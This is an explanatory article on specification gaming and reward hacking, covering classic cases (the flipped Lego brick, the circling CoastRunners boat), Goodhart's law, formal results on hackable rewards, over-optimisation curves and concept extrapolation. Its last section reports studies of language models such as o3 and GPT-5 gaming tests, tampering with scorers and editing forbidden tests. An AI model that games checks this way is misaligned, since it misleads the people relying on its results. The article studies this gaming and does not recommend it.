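# Specification gaming, the gap between reward and intent, and the case for concept extrapolation

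## What is the gap between a reward and what its designers meant?

Specification gaming is behaviour in which an AI system meets the literal terms of its task without bringing about the outcome its designers wanted. This definition follows *Specification gaming* (2020), an article from the AI laboratory DeepMind by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, who had by then collected around 60 examples. The problem is studied in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably on human intentions and values. The worry is much older than computers. In the Greek myth, King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then his food turned to gold too. The problem takes a particular form in machine learning because a learning system needs a number to improve, and someone has to decide what that number measures.

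Most of the standard examples come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. At each step the system, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action; the surroundings change, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses its actions is its policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable parameters, and training nudges those parameters, over many attempts, towards whatever earns more reward. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, write the quantity to maximise as

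$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r(x_t, u_t)\right]$$

where θ stands for the parameters, x_t for the state at step t, u_t for the action, r for the reward, and γ for a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The sum is the total reward from one attempt, and 𝔼 averages it over the attempts that the policy would produce. The designers' purpose enters this expression only through r. If r leaves something out, nothing else in the formula puts it back.

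### Wish, formula and behaviour

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, uses the example of a robot carrying a mug across a room to separate three things that people tend to conflate when they talk about "the robot's goal". The ideal specification is what the designers want, which is for the robot to get the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The design specification is the formula they write down, which might penalise slowness and a wrong final position and encourage the robot to keep its distance from other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot does after training on that formula. According to Analytics India Magazine, DeepMind's researchers glossed these terms as "wishes", "blueprint" and "behaviour".

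The wish is the intended objective, and the formula is its proxy. We can directly observe only the robot's behaviour, but much of the argument about alignment concerns what a trained system *pursues*, meaning only the outcome its policy keeps bringing about when circumstances change. Two systems can behave identically throughout training and still pursue different outcomes. The proxy may fail to capture the intention, and, separately, the system may learn to pursue something other than the proxy.

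### The flipped block and the circling boat

The best-known case of a proxy failing to capture an intention involves stacking Lego bricks. Popov and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another, with 7.5 seconds for each attempt. The obvious reward is one point for a finished stack and nothing otherwise. The arm learned nothing from this reward because random movement almost never produces a stack. The researchers then added smaller rewards for progress along the way, a technique called reward shaping: 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it, and the full point for stacking it.

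The published formula counts the brick as grasped if it is at least 3 centimetres above the table, on the reasoning that only an arm holding the brick could get it there. That reasoning depends on which part of the brick the formula measures. At one stage of the design, the researchers calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point, and the agent flipped the brick over to collect it. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward was based on the height of the red brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raised that face, so the agent earned its reward without the much harder task of lifting the brick and placing it on the blue one.

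Retellings have made the episode sound bigger than it was. Popov and colleagues describe it in part of one sentence, alongside two other errors: a grasp that was no use for stacking, and an agent that would not stack because it would lose its grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. The team found these errors while designing the reward and went on to train policies that completed the stack from 95.5% of 1,000 random starts. The example is still a good one because the reward omitted conditions that people stacking bricks never need to be told. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a complete description of the wanted outcome would also have to require that the top face be above the bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block.

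The other famous case is the boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most people understand the goal of the video game CoastRunners as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

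The block's designers had made a mistake in a formula, whereas OpenAI had adopted an existing score that had seemed to serve human players well enough. A better driver would still have circled, because circling earned more than completing the course in the normal way could, and further training on the same score would only have reinforced the circling.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore place the fault in the specification, not the learning algorithm. Someone testing algorithms may even welcome the lagoon trick, since the agent found an unexpected way to do what the score rewarded. Such tricks become a problem when someone wants a boat race or a stack of bricks. A weak algorithm may never find the loophole and so may come closer to the intended result, whereas a strong one can find an intricate solution that the designers never considered. On this argument, accurate specification becomes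 more important as algorithms improve. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block to Move 37, the move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in a game against Lee Sedol. Both were unexpected solutions, and the researchers concede that they have no objective way to distinguish welcome solutions from unwelcome ones.

Errors like the flipped block tend to show up before anyone deploys the system, and Rudner and Toner worry more about those that don't. A platform that trains its recommendation system to maximise time on the site may end up serving extremist material to users who find it engaging. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired, so the tool's proxy for a strong candidate was resemblance to past hires. The engineers took several months to discover that it gave lower ratings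 to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool in practice.

### Reward hacking, wireheading and goal misgeneralisation

The block and the boat are also cases of reward hacking, which is specification gaming in which the system exploits a reward signal or an automatic scorer. Not all specification gaming needs a scorer. Rudner and Toner describe managers who want their staff to understand a topic and require everyone to attend a yearly training session, which the staff mostly ignore. The staff have met the requirement as written without exploiting a scorer.

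Some writers use "reward hacking" for any exploitation of a bad objective, while others reserve it for interference with the reward signal itself. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, treats hackability as a property of a pair of reward functions, so researchers can ask whether a proxy is hackable before training any agent on it.

In wireheading, or reward tampering, a system takes control of the reward channel or the measuring device instead of changing the thing being measured. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI whose task is to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as measured by a network of sensors. If the AI can access the sensors, it can produce good readings without removing any carbon dioxide. The boat hit real targets and the game counted them correctly, whereas wireheading would have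 meant changing the counter.

Wireheading is still a failure of the proxy to capture the intention, because the designers wanted less carbon dioxide but specified low readings. Their mistake was to assume, perhaps without noticing, that the agent cannot affect its own specification. That assumption holds inside a sealed simulator. Krakovna and colleagues observe that outside one, a reward function is stored on a computer and human preferences are in people's heads, and an agent may be able to influence both. In their milder example, a traffic system nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach, so the users end up satisfied and the system's reward is high.

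Asking people to judge the results instead of writing a formula does not remove the difficulty either. Krakovna and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. The proxy for grasping was human approval of what the camera showed, and the agent learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object so that the evaluators thought it had a grip.

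In all of these cases the system does well on the proxy. Goal misgeneralisation happens at the other gap, between the proxy and what the system learns to pursue, and it can happen even when the reward is exactly right. The system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, an expert in the same world always visited them in the correct order, so the agent earned reward by following it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert too, even though it could observe the negative reward it was receiving.

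The sphere task differs from the boat example in its reward. The boat's score rose as its behaviour got worse by the designers' standards, which suggests the score was flawed. In the sphere task, the score correctly fell, but the agent carried on. Inspecting the reward function would not have revealed a mistake, and nobody could have used the agent's training record to distinguish "visit the spheres in the correct order" from "follow the other agent", because both goals led to the same behaviour until the expert changed.

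The same can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. Gopher could handle new expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked at least one question before answering, such as "What's 6?". Every example had included a question, and the model had apparently learned that asking was part of the task.

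A failure can involve both specification gaming and misgeneralisation. If designers train a reward model (a network that predicts human judgements) and use its predictions as the reward, the model can generalise badly to situations its human judges never saw. An agent that exploits the resulting error is gaming its specification, but the specification is wrong because the reward model misgeneralised. Clark and Amodei of OpenAI anticipated a version of this problem in 2016. One remedy they suggested for the boat was to train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, which would favour finishing the race because finishing usually matters in racing games. They added that this extrapolation could also be faulty, since an agent used to games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat doing so as minor where the stakes are higher.

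### Concept extrapolation

Concept extrapolation is a research programme that treats this kind of extrapolation as the central problem. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began it in 2020 with a post on model splintering, his term for the breakdown of features or concepts when a system moves from one model of the world to another. The post heads his sequence *Generalised models*. Aligned AI, the company he founded in Oxford with Rebecca Gorman, followed in February 2022. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, lists her as chief executive and him as chief technology officer. The EA Forum's entry *Aligned AI* describes the company as a benefit corporation working to reduce existential risk from AI through value extrapolation, which is concept extrapolation applied to values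 and goals. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, Armstrong repeated the company's claim that solving value extrapolation would be "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". The 2023 primer by Franklin and colleagues, including Gorman and Armstrong, defines concept extrapolation as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from the narrow context that defined it and extend it safely to a more general one. It applies the idea to goal misgeneralisation, wireheading and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises for it. The primer argues that in each case a correlation that held in the original setting breaks in a new one, and the system has no sound way of carrying the concept across. It makes this argument in a few short paragraphs and offers no experiment of its own in support.

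## Why does optimising a proxy pull it away from the intended objective?

Designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in the cases they have looked at. An optimiser searches beyond those cases for anything that scores highly on the proxy, so it finds errors in the proxy as well as the outcomes the designers intended. The economist Charles Goodhart, after whom Goodhart's law is named, noticed something similar in British monetary policy. In a 1975 line quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), he wrote that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

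### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of the failures that people call Goodhart's law.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. A basketball team that drafts on height alone gets very tall players, but not the best ones. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. Longer answers may be better among those of ordinary length, for instance, but stop being better when they get very long. In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone games the measure, as when universities rejected their most qualified applicants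 to look selective and climb the rankings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the two examples about answer length, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the one about universities.

These failures differ in how much damage they can do. Suppose the proxy is the true value plus independent noise that averages zero, and both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. Gao and colleagues show that an option with proxy score s then has an expected true value of

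$$\mu + \frac{v}{v + w}\,(s - \mu)$$

where μ is the average true value, v the variance of the true value and w the variance of the noise. The fraction is the share of any gain in the proxy that is real. If the noise varies as much as the true value does, half of the gain is real and half is luck. The designer ends up disappointed, but a higher proxy score still means a higher expected true value, however hard anyone optimises. Regressional Goodhart of this simple sort therefore can't explain cases in which the true value *falls* while the proxy climbs.

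How far optimisation pulls a proxy away from its objective depends partly on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous successes, the correlation with the goal becomes negative among the top values of the measure. A designer could therefore find a good correlation across thousands of ordinary cases and still get a bad result by choosing the highest scorer.

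The other explanation is extremal Goodhart, which is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* treats the regressional variant as the easiest to correct for, because a designer who knows how noisy the proxy is can use Bayes' rule to discount the scores. The paper compares the difference between the two variants to the difference between interpolating among known points and extrapolating beyond them. This makes extremal Goodhart the variant closest to the concerns of concept extrapolation.

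### Hackable pairs of rewards

All of this concerns how a proxy behaves on average, or at the extremes. Skalse and colleagues ask a more basic question: could improving a policy by the proxy ever make it worse in truth? Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its total under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

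$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no two policies come out in opposite orders like this, the pair is unhackable. Ties don't count against it.

Take an invented cleaning robot that earns a reward for every unit of dust it collects. It has three policies.

| Policy | Proxy: dust collected | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the house | 10 | 10 |
| Stand idle | 0 | 0 |
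| Dump dust and collect it again | 50 | 2 |

If the robot can only clean or idle, the proxy is flawless, because cleaning scores highest in both columns. If it can also dump, switching from cleaning to dumping raises the proxy from 10 to 50 but lowers the true value from 10 to 2. The reward function is the same in both cases and only the set of available policies differs, which is why the definition has to mention a set of policies.

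Suppose the designers notice and reduce the reward for dust that the robot itself has dropped, so that dumping now scores 5 on the proxy. The proxy and the true reward then rank the three policies in the same order: cleaning, dumping, idling. But most reinforcement learning works with stochastic policies, which choose by probabilities. If the robot cleans with probability 0.35 and otherwise idles, its expected score is 3.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Dumping scores 5 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so it ranks above this mixture on the proxy but below it on the true reward. The same reversal occurs for any probability of cleaning between 0.2 and 0.5. The designers can eliminate it only by making dumping score exactly 2, which makes the proxy identical to the true reward.

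Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. A reward function is trivial if every policy gets the same value from it, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial. When a policy can commit at the start to one of two plans, as the coin-tossing robot does, the proof is the argument just given. When policies must choose afresh at every step, the proof is harder and uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two such sums weight behaviour differently, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other, and that change is available if the policy set leaves room for small changes in every direction.

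The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets have room for small changes in every direction. But if we consider only a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the proof by requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. This rules out cases like the robot that can only clean or idle. It has just two policies, so a proxy that distinguishes them must either agree completely with the true reward or reverse it.

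The theorem rests on a definition of hackability that Skalse and colleagues themselves call "arguably too strict". Two rewards count as hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite orders, even if no training run would ever find that pair. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. An agent that solved climate change when it was supposed to be washing dishes would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, but nobody expects it to find that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that unhackability is too restrictive a condition to be useful, because only the true reward, up to scaling, can meet it. On this account, a better definition would first say what makes a proxy reasonable, and then set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

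The objection is fair if the goal is to sort good proxies from bad ones. The theorem is still useful because it rules out the hope that some cleverly simplified reward might be safe to optimise whatever the optimiser does. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to prevent reward hacking by limiting the available policies or the optimisation, or else do without reward optimisation. They stress that a hackable pair is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

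### What happens to the things a proxy omits

Leaving something out of a reward isn't always harmful. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because no combination of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth less to the owner.

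*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when a proxy that omits something a person values is certain to lead to a bad outcome. In its model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so they cannot all increase without limit. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then changes the world step by step, pushing the proxy towards its highest attainable value.

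Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, and improve its score, so the state would not be final. The robot lowers the omitted attributes only because doing so frees resources without reducing its proxy score.

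An omitted attribute's minimum may be tolerable, though. People might care about the noise a robot makes, and the loudest noise it can make might be a mild nuisance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem therefore gives two conditions that together guarantee a ruinous result, with utility below any chosen level u, however low, for every incomplete proxy of the kind described. The first is that the states that are both feasible and worth at least u form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are a typical way of meeting the compactness condition, because each further unit of a counted attribute adds less utility, or takes more resources, while losses elsewhere keep growing.

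Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises this proxy, overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, because the system diverts users' limited attention away from diversity and well-being. They tried every pair of the four attributes as the proxy, and utility eventually became negative each time.

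Dropping any one of the result's assumptions changes the outcome. If the robot can keep the omitted attributes fixed, improving a suitable proxy also increases utility. If a person can replace the proxy as the world changes, and the robot wastes no resources, then a proxy made up of the attributes that currently matter most guarantees improvement for a short distance. The person can repeat such steps as long as the robot moves slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with their power to change its objective. If the robot stops early, it may do so before utility starts to fall.

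### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure where that stretch ends. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model trains on the scores of a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements to trace a whole curve would be too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of the humans and called its scores the gold reward. They used 100,000 comparisons labelled by this model to train and check smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise a language model against one of these proxies and measure the gold reward at every stage.

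The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n selection: the language model writes n answers, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. To express how far this moves the model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y)}\right]$$

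For each answer y, the fraction compares its probability under the optimised policy π with its probability under the initial policy. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the answers that the optimised policy gives. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the optimised policy comes to favour answers that were once rare. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward under best-of-n follows

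$$R(d) = d(a - bd)$$

where a sets how fast the reward rises at first and b how soon it turns down. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the reward is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It is back to zero at d = 10, and from there on the optimised model is worse than the one the researchers started with. The proxy score, meanwhile, keeps climbing. These round numbers are only for illustration. Reaching d = 5 would mean picking the best of roughly 200 billion answers, whereas the largest best-of-n experiment used 60,000, which is a d of about 3.2. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a logarithm in it, d(a − b log d), and needed far more divergence both to improve the model and to spoil it.

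Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment with n = 60,000, so the formula predicted the later results rather than being fitted to them. They suggest that regressional Goodhart accounts for part of the shortfall in a, and that b mostly reflects extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the answers away from those the reward model was trained on and its scores become less reliable. This fits their finding that b shrinks smoothly as the reward model gets larger. They did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial Goodhart and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models were. Because the gold reward was also a model, the experiment could not measure any difference between what people's labels reward and what people intend, which would be in addition to the gap the curve describes.

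Later work has largely confirmed the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used judgements from GPT-4, a language model, in place of the gold reward, and the formula had half the error of a simple quadratic fit. Over-optimisation remained after correcting for length, so longer answers alone do not explain the models' decline.

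The amount of preference data was a loose end. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but could not describe the effect as neatly as that of model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a law for it. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a designer has M comparisons and allows the policy a divergence of at most K, they prove that the gain Δ in expected true reward satisfies

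$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

Aouad and colleagues derive the two terms inside the minimum separately. For the first, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t, and choosing the best t reduces this bound to σ√(2K). This explains why the gold reward initially rises in proportion to d. For the second, M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the data give no basis for preferring any other answer, so the gain is at most that of the best answer compared. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number, so doubling the ceiling would require raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power. The researchers advise letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data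 and no faster.

They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the predicted form explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line in M. With noisy labels, the plain logarithm did slightly better than the predicted form for that proxy, but the tests on larger proxies with noiseless labels favoured the square root. The evidence is therefore strong for slow, roughly logarithmic growth but weaker for the exact formula.

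The proof explains why the true reward rises and reaches a ceiling, but not why it then falls. In the idealised setting, the proxy can be the best statistical estimate of each answer's reward given the comparisons. In that case, the expected true reward equals the expected proxy reward, so optimising past the ceiling wastes effort but does no harm. For the true reward to drop, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy must have errors that its scores don't account for, for instance because it confidently rates answers unlike any in its training data.

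Larger reward models may not reduce this problem as smoothly as the 2022 results suggested. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available reward models, from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs consisting of a good answer and one designed to exploit the scorer. On average, they scored the good answer higher between 68% and 84% of the time, and the largest did worse than several much smaller models in most categories. Different developers trained these models in different ways, so the comparison doesn't refute the trend that Gao and colleagues found by varying size alone, but it does mean that size isn't a reliable guide for choosing an off-the-shelf reward model.

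### Do more capable optimisers game more?

The theorems above don't quite establish Krakovna and colleagues' argument that specification matters more as algorithms improve. Only Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result requires optimisation without limit, and its guarantee of ruin applies only as the proxy approaches its highest attainable value. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about how far the optimiser goes or what route it takes, so they prove only that a bad step exists. Aouad and colleagues' bound is for a limited budget. Experiments are needed to find out what a stronger but still finite optimiser will do with a flawed proxy.

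Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiments. They built nine flawed proxies across four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose management and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained increasingly powerful agents, mostly by enlarging the neural network, but also by training for longer or giving the agent finer control or better observations. In five of the nine cases, more powerful agents did better on the proxy but worse on the intended objective. In four of those five, the change was sudden, which the researchers call a phase transition.

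One of the traffic cases shows such a threshold. The designers want short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of the cars. The agent controls cars joining a motorway from a slip road. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road and never merge. The many cars already on the motorway then kept up their speed, which raised the average, but the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck. The smaller networks' results gave little sign that this would happen.

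Pan and colleagues also found that hacking was not limited to proxies that were poor from the start. In all but one of the settings they examined, proxy and true reward were positively correlated, often strongly, even for agents that had learned to exploit the difference. A good correlation on observed behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the behaviour that further optimisation will find.

But in four of the nine cases, greater power did not cause this damage. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, so both rewards rose. The skills that raise the proxy reward may or may not help with the intended task, depending on where the proxy's errors lie.

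Gao and colleagues compared language-model policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found no evidence that the larger one gamed the proxy more. The larger policy performed better before optimisation and gained less from it, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. They acknowledge that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

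Recent experiments with language models give mixed results on whether larger models hack their rewards more. In the coding tasks of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model of 1.5 billion parameters hardly ever hacked its evaluator, while models of 7 to 8 billion from three different families did so in nearly half of cases. The small model had also failed to learn much about what the evaluator would accept, and a system can't exploit a flaw it can't represent. The difference between the model sizes looks like one of Pan and colleagues' thresholds. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, larger models hacked less, especially when the researchers also improved the reward, but even a 32-billion-parameter model still hacked sometimes under the best conditions.

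*SpecBench* (2026) suggests how greater capability can reduce gaming. It gives coding agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, then runs hidden tests to check whether the program works. Strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the visible tests. The weaker ones failed many more of the hidden tests, apparently because they had patched together code for each visible test, whereas the stronger ones had worked out what the specification required and built it. Pan and colleagues' traffic agent had no such specification, only a numerical reward, so greater capability could only help it raise that number. A model that can understand what its designers want, and is able to do it, can score highly without gaming. Even so, none of the strongest models completely closed the gap between visible and hidden test results, and the models also differed in much besides capability, including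 their training.

A model can earn the reward honestly only if it can do the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models in text-based games with deliberately planted loopholes, and most of them hacked steadily more often as the games got harder. The rate of gaming could therefore stay level as capability rises if people give better models harder work. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, found no significant overall trend by model release date. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as capability increased. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates on problems with ambiguous instructions, though the benchmark contains only nine of those.

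## How often do today's AI systems game their specifications?

Measured rates of gaming in current language models range from under 1% to over 90%, and a single model can appear near both ends of that range. Most measurements come from tests of agents, here meaning language models that can run programs, edit files or search the web over many steps. These tests usually involve coding, because a program can score the result automatically and a person can check afterwards how the agent earned its score. Evaluators mostly call the behaviour cheating or reward hacking, and they disagree about what counts.

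### Hacks that a model can recognise

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, described many cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which focuses on OpenAI's o3 model. METR counts a run as reward hacking if the model tries to raise its score by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scorer had already worked out, returned it, and interfered with the scorer's timing.

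On HCAST, a set of software tasks, METR found hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs. On RE-Bench, which poses problems in AI research, it found hacking in roughly 30% of runs, and on one task o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suspects that hacking was more common on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. METR adds that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and that it ran them with different supporting software.

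These figures are probably too low. METR looked for hacks on RE-Bench by inspecting unusually high scores. On HCAST, it had another language model read the transcripts, and people reviewed whatever the model flagged. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, it found five hacks in total, only two of which were caught by both methods.

METR's more surprising finding is that o3 sometimes said its own hacks did not fit the user's intention. Language models can describe what their designers want, whereas the boat in CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what racing is for, so nobody could say it knew it was gaming the score. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its hack was what the user wanted.

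Telling o3 not to hack made little difference. METR tried several wordings of the instructions for one RE-Bench task, with 20 runs each, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results. o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 70% with "Please do not reward hack". The rate was also 70% when the instructions said that researchers would use the work to fight Alzheimer's disease, and 95% when they asked o3 to use only methods that the designer likely intended. Each run accounts for five percentage points, so the differences between wordings mean little, but o3 planned a hack in most runs under every wording.

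METR paid people to attempt the same tasks, offering more money for better scores, and knows of only one who hacked in a comparable way. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. METR also acknowledges that a model might treat the tests as puzzles in which unconventional solutions are fair. METR thinks o3 learned to hack during training, since it earns no reward during these tests.

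### Tests that an honest program must fail

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating without having to judge each transcript. They altered the tests in two existing sets of programming problems to contradict the written task, so that a function that should return 2, for example, had to return 3 to pass. In the main experiments, they instructed the model to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. A program that follows the written task fails the altered tests, so a model's cheating rate is the share of tasks it passes.

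One set contains 349 repairs to real software and the other 103 self-contained problems. When Zhong and colleagues altered a single expected answer in each task, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repairs but only 2.9% (three) of the self-contained problems. The difference in tasks may not explain the whole gap, because the model had several tools for the repairs and none for the self-contained problems, and Zhong and colleagues found that models with more tools tended to cheat more. They also made a version of each task whose tests required two different results in the same situation, and GPT-5 still passed 54% of the repairs. This lower figure is in some ways more informative, because a model can pass a single wrong test by writing the code it requires, whereas no straightforward program can satisfy two contradictory tests. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade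 it. Others wrote code that detected when it was being tested, or that gave a different answer the second time.

The rate depended heavily on the instructions and on whether the model had another way out. These results all come from the contradictory version.

| Tasks and conditions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained problems, loose instructions | 92% | over 85% |
| Self-contained problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
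| Repairs, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| Repairs, strict instructions and an option to hand the task to a person | 9% | 12% |

Under the loosest instructions, the model had to both follow the written task and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so it is debatable whether a model that chose the tests was gaming the specification. But both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when the demand to pass the tests was removed.

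METR had found that instructions made little difference, even for o3, which appears in both studies. The results most likely differ because METR's extra sentences mostly told the model what not to do, while the strict instructions in ImpossibleBench also gave it the alternative of stopping and reporting the fault. The option to hand over the task gave the model a more formal alternative, though it helped much less with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

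ImpossibleBench also supports METR's suspicion that models cheat more when they can see how they are scored. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored their scores on those tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, but not from cheating in other ways.

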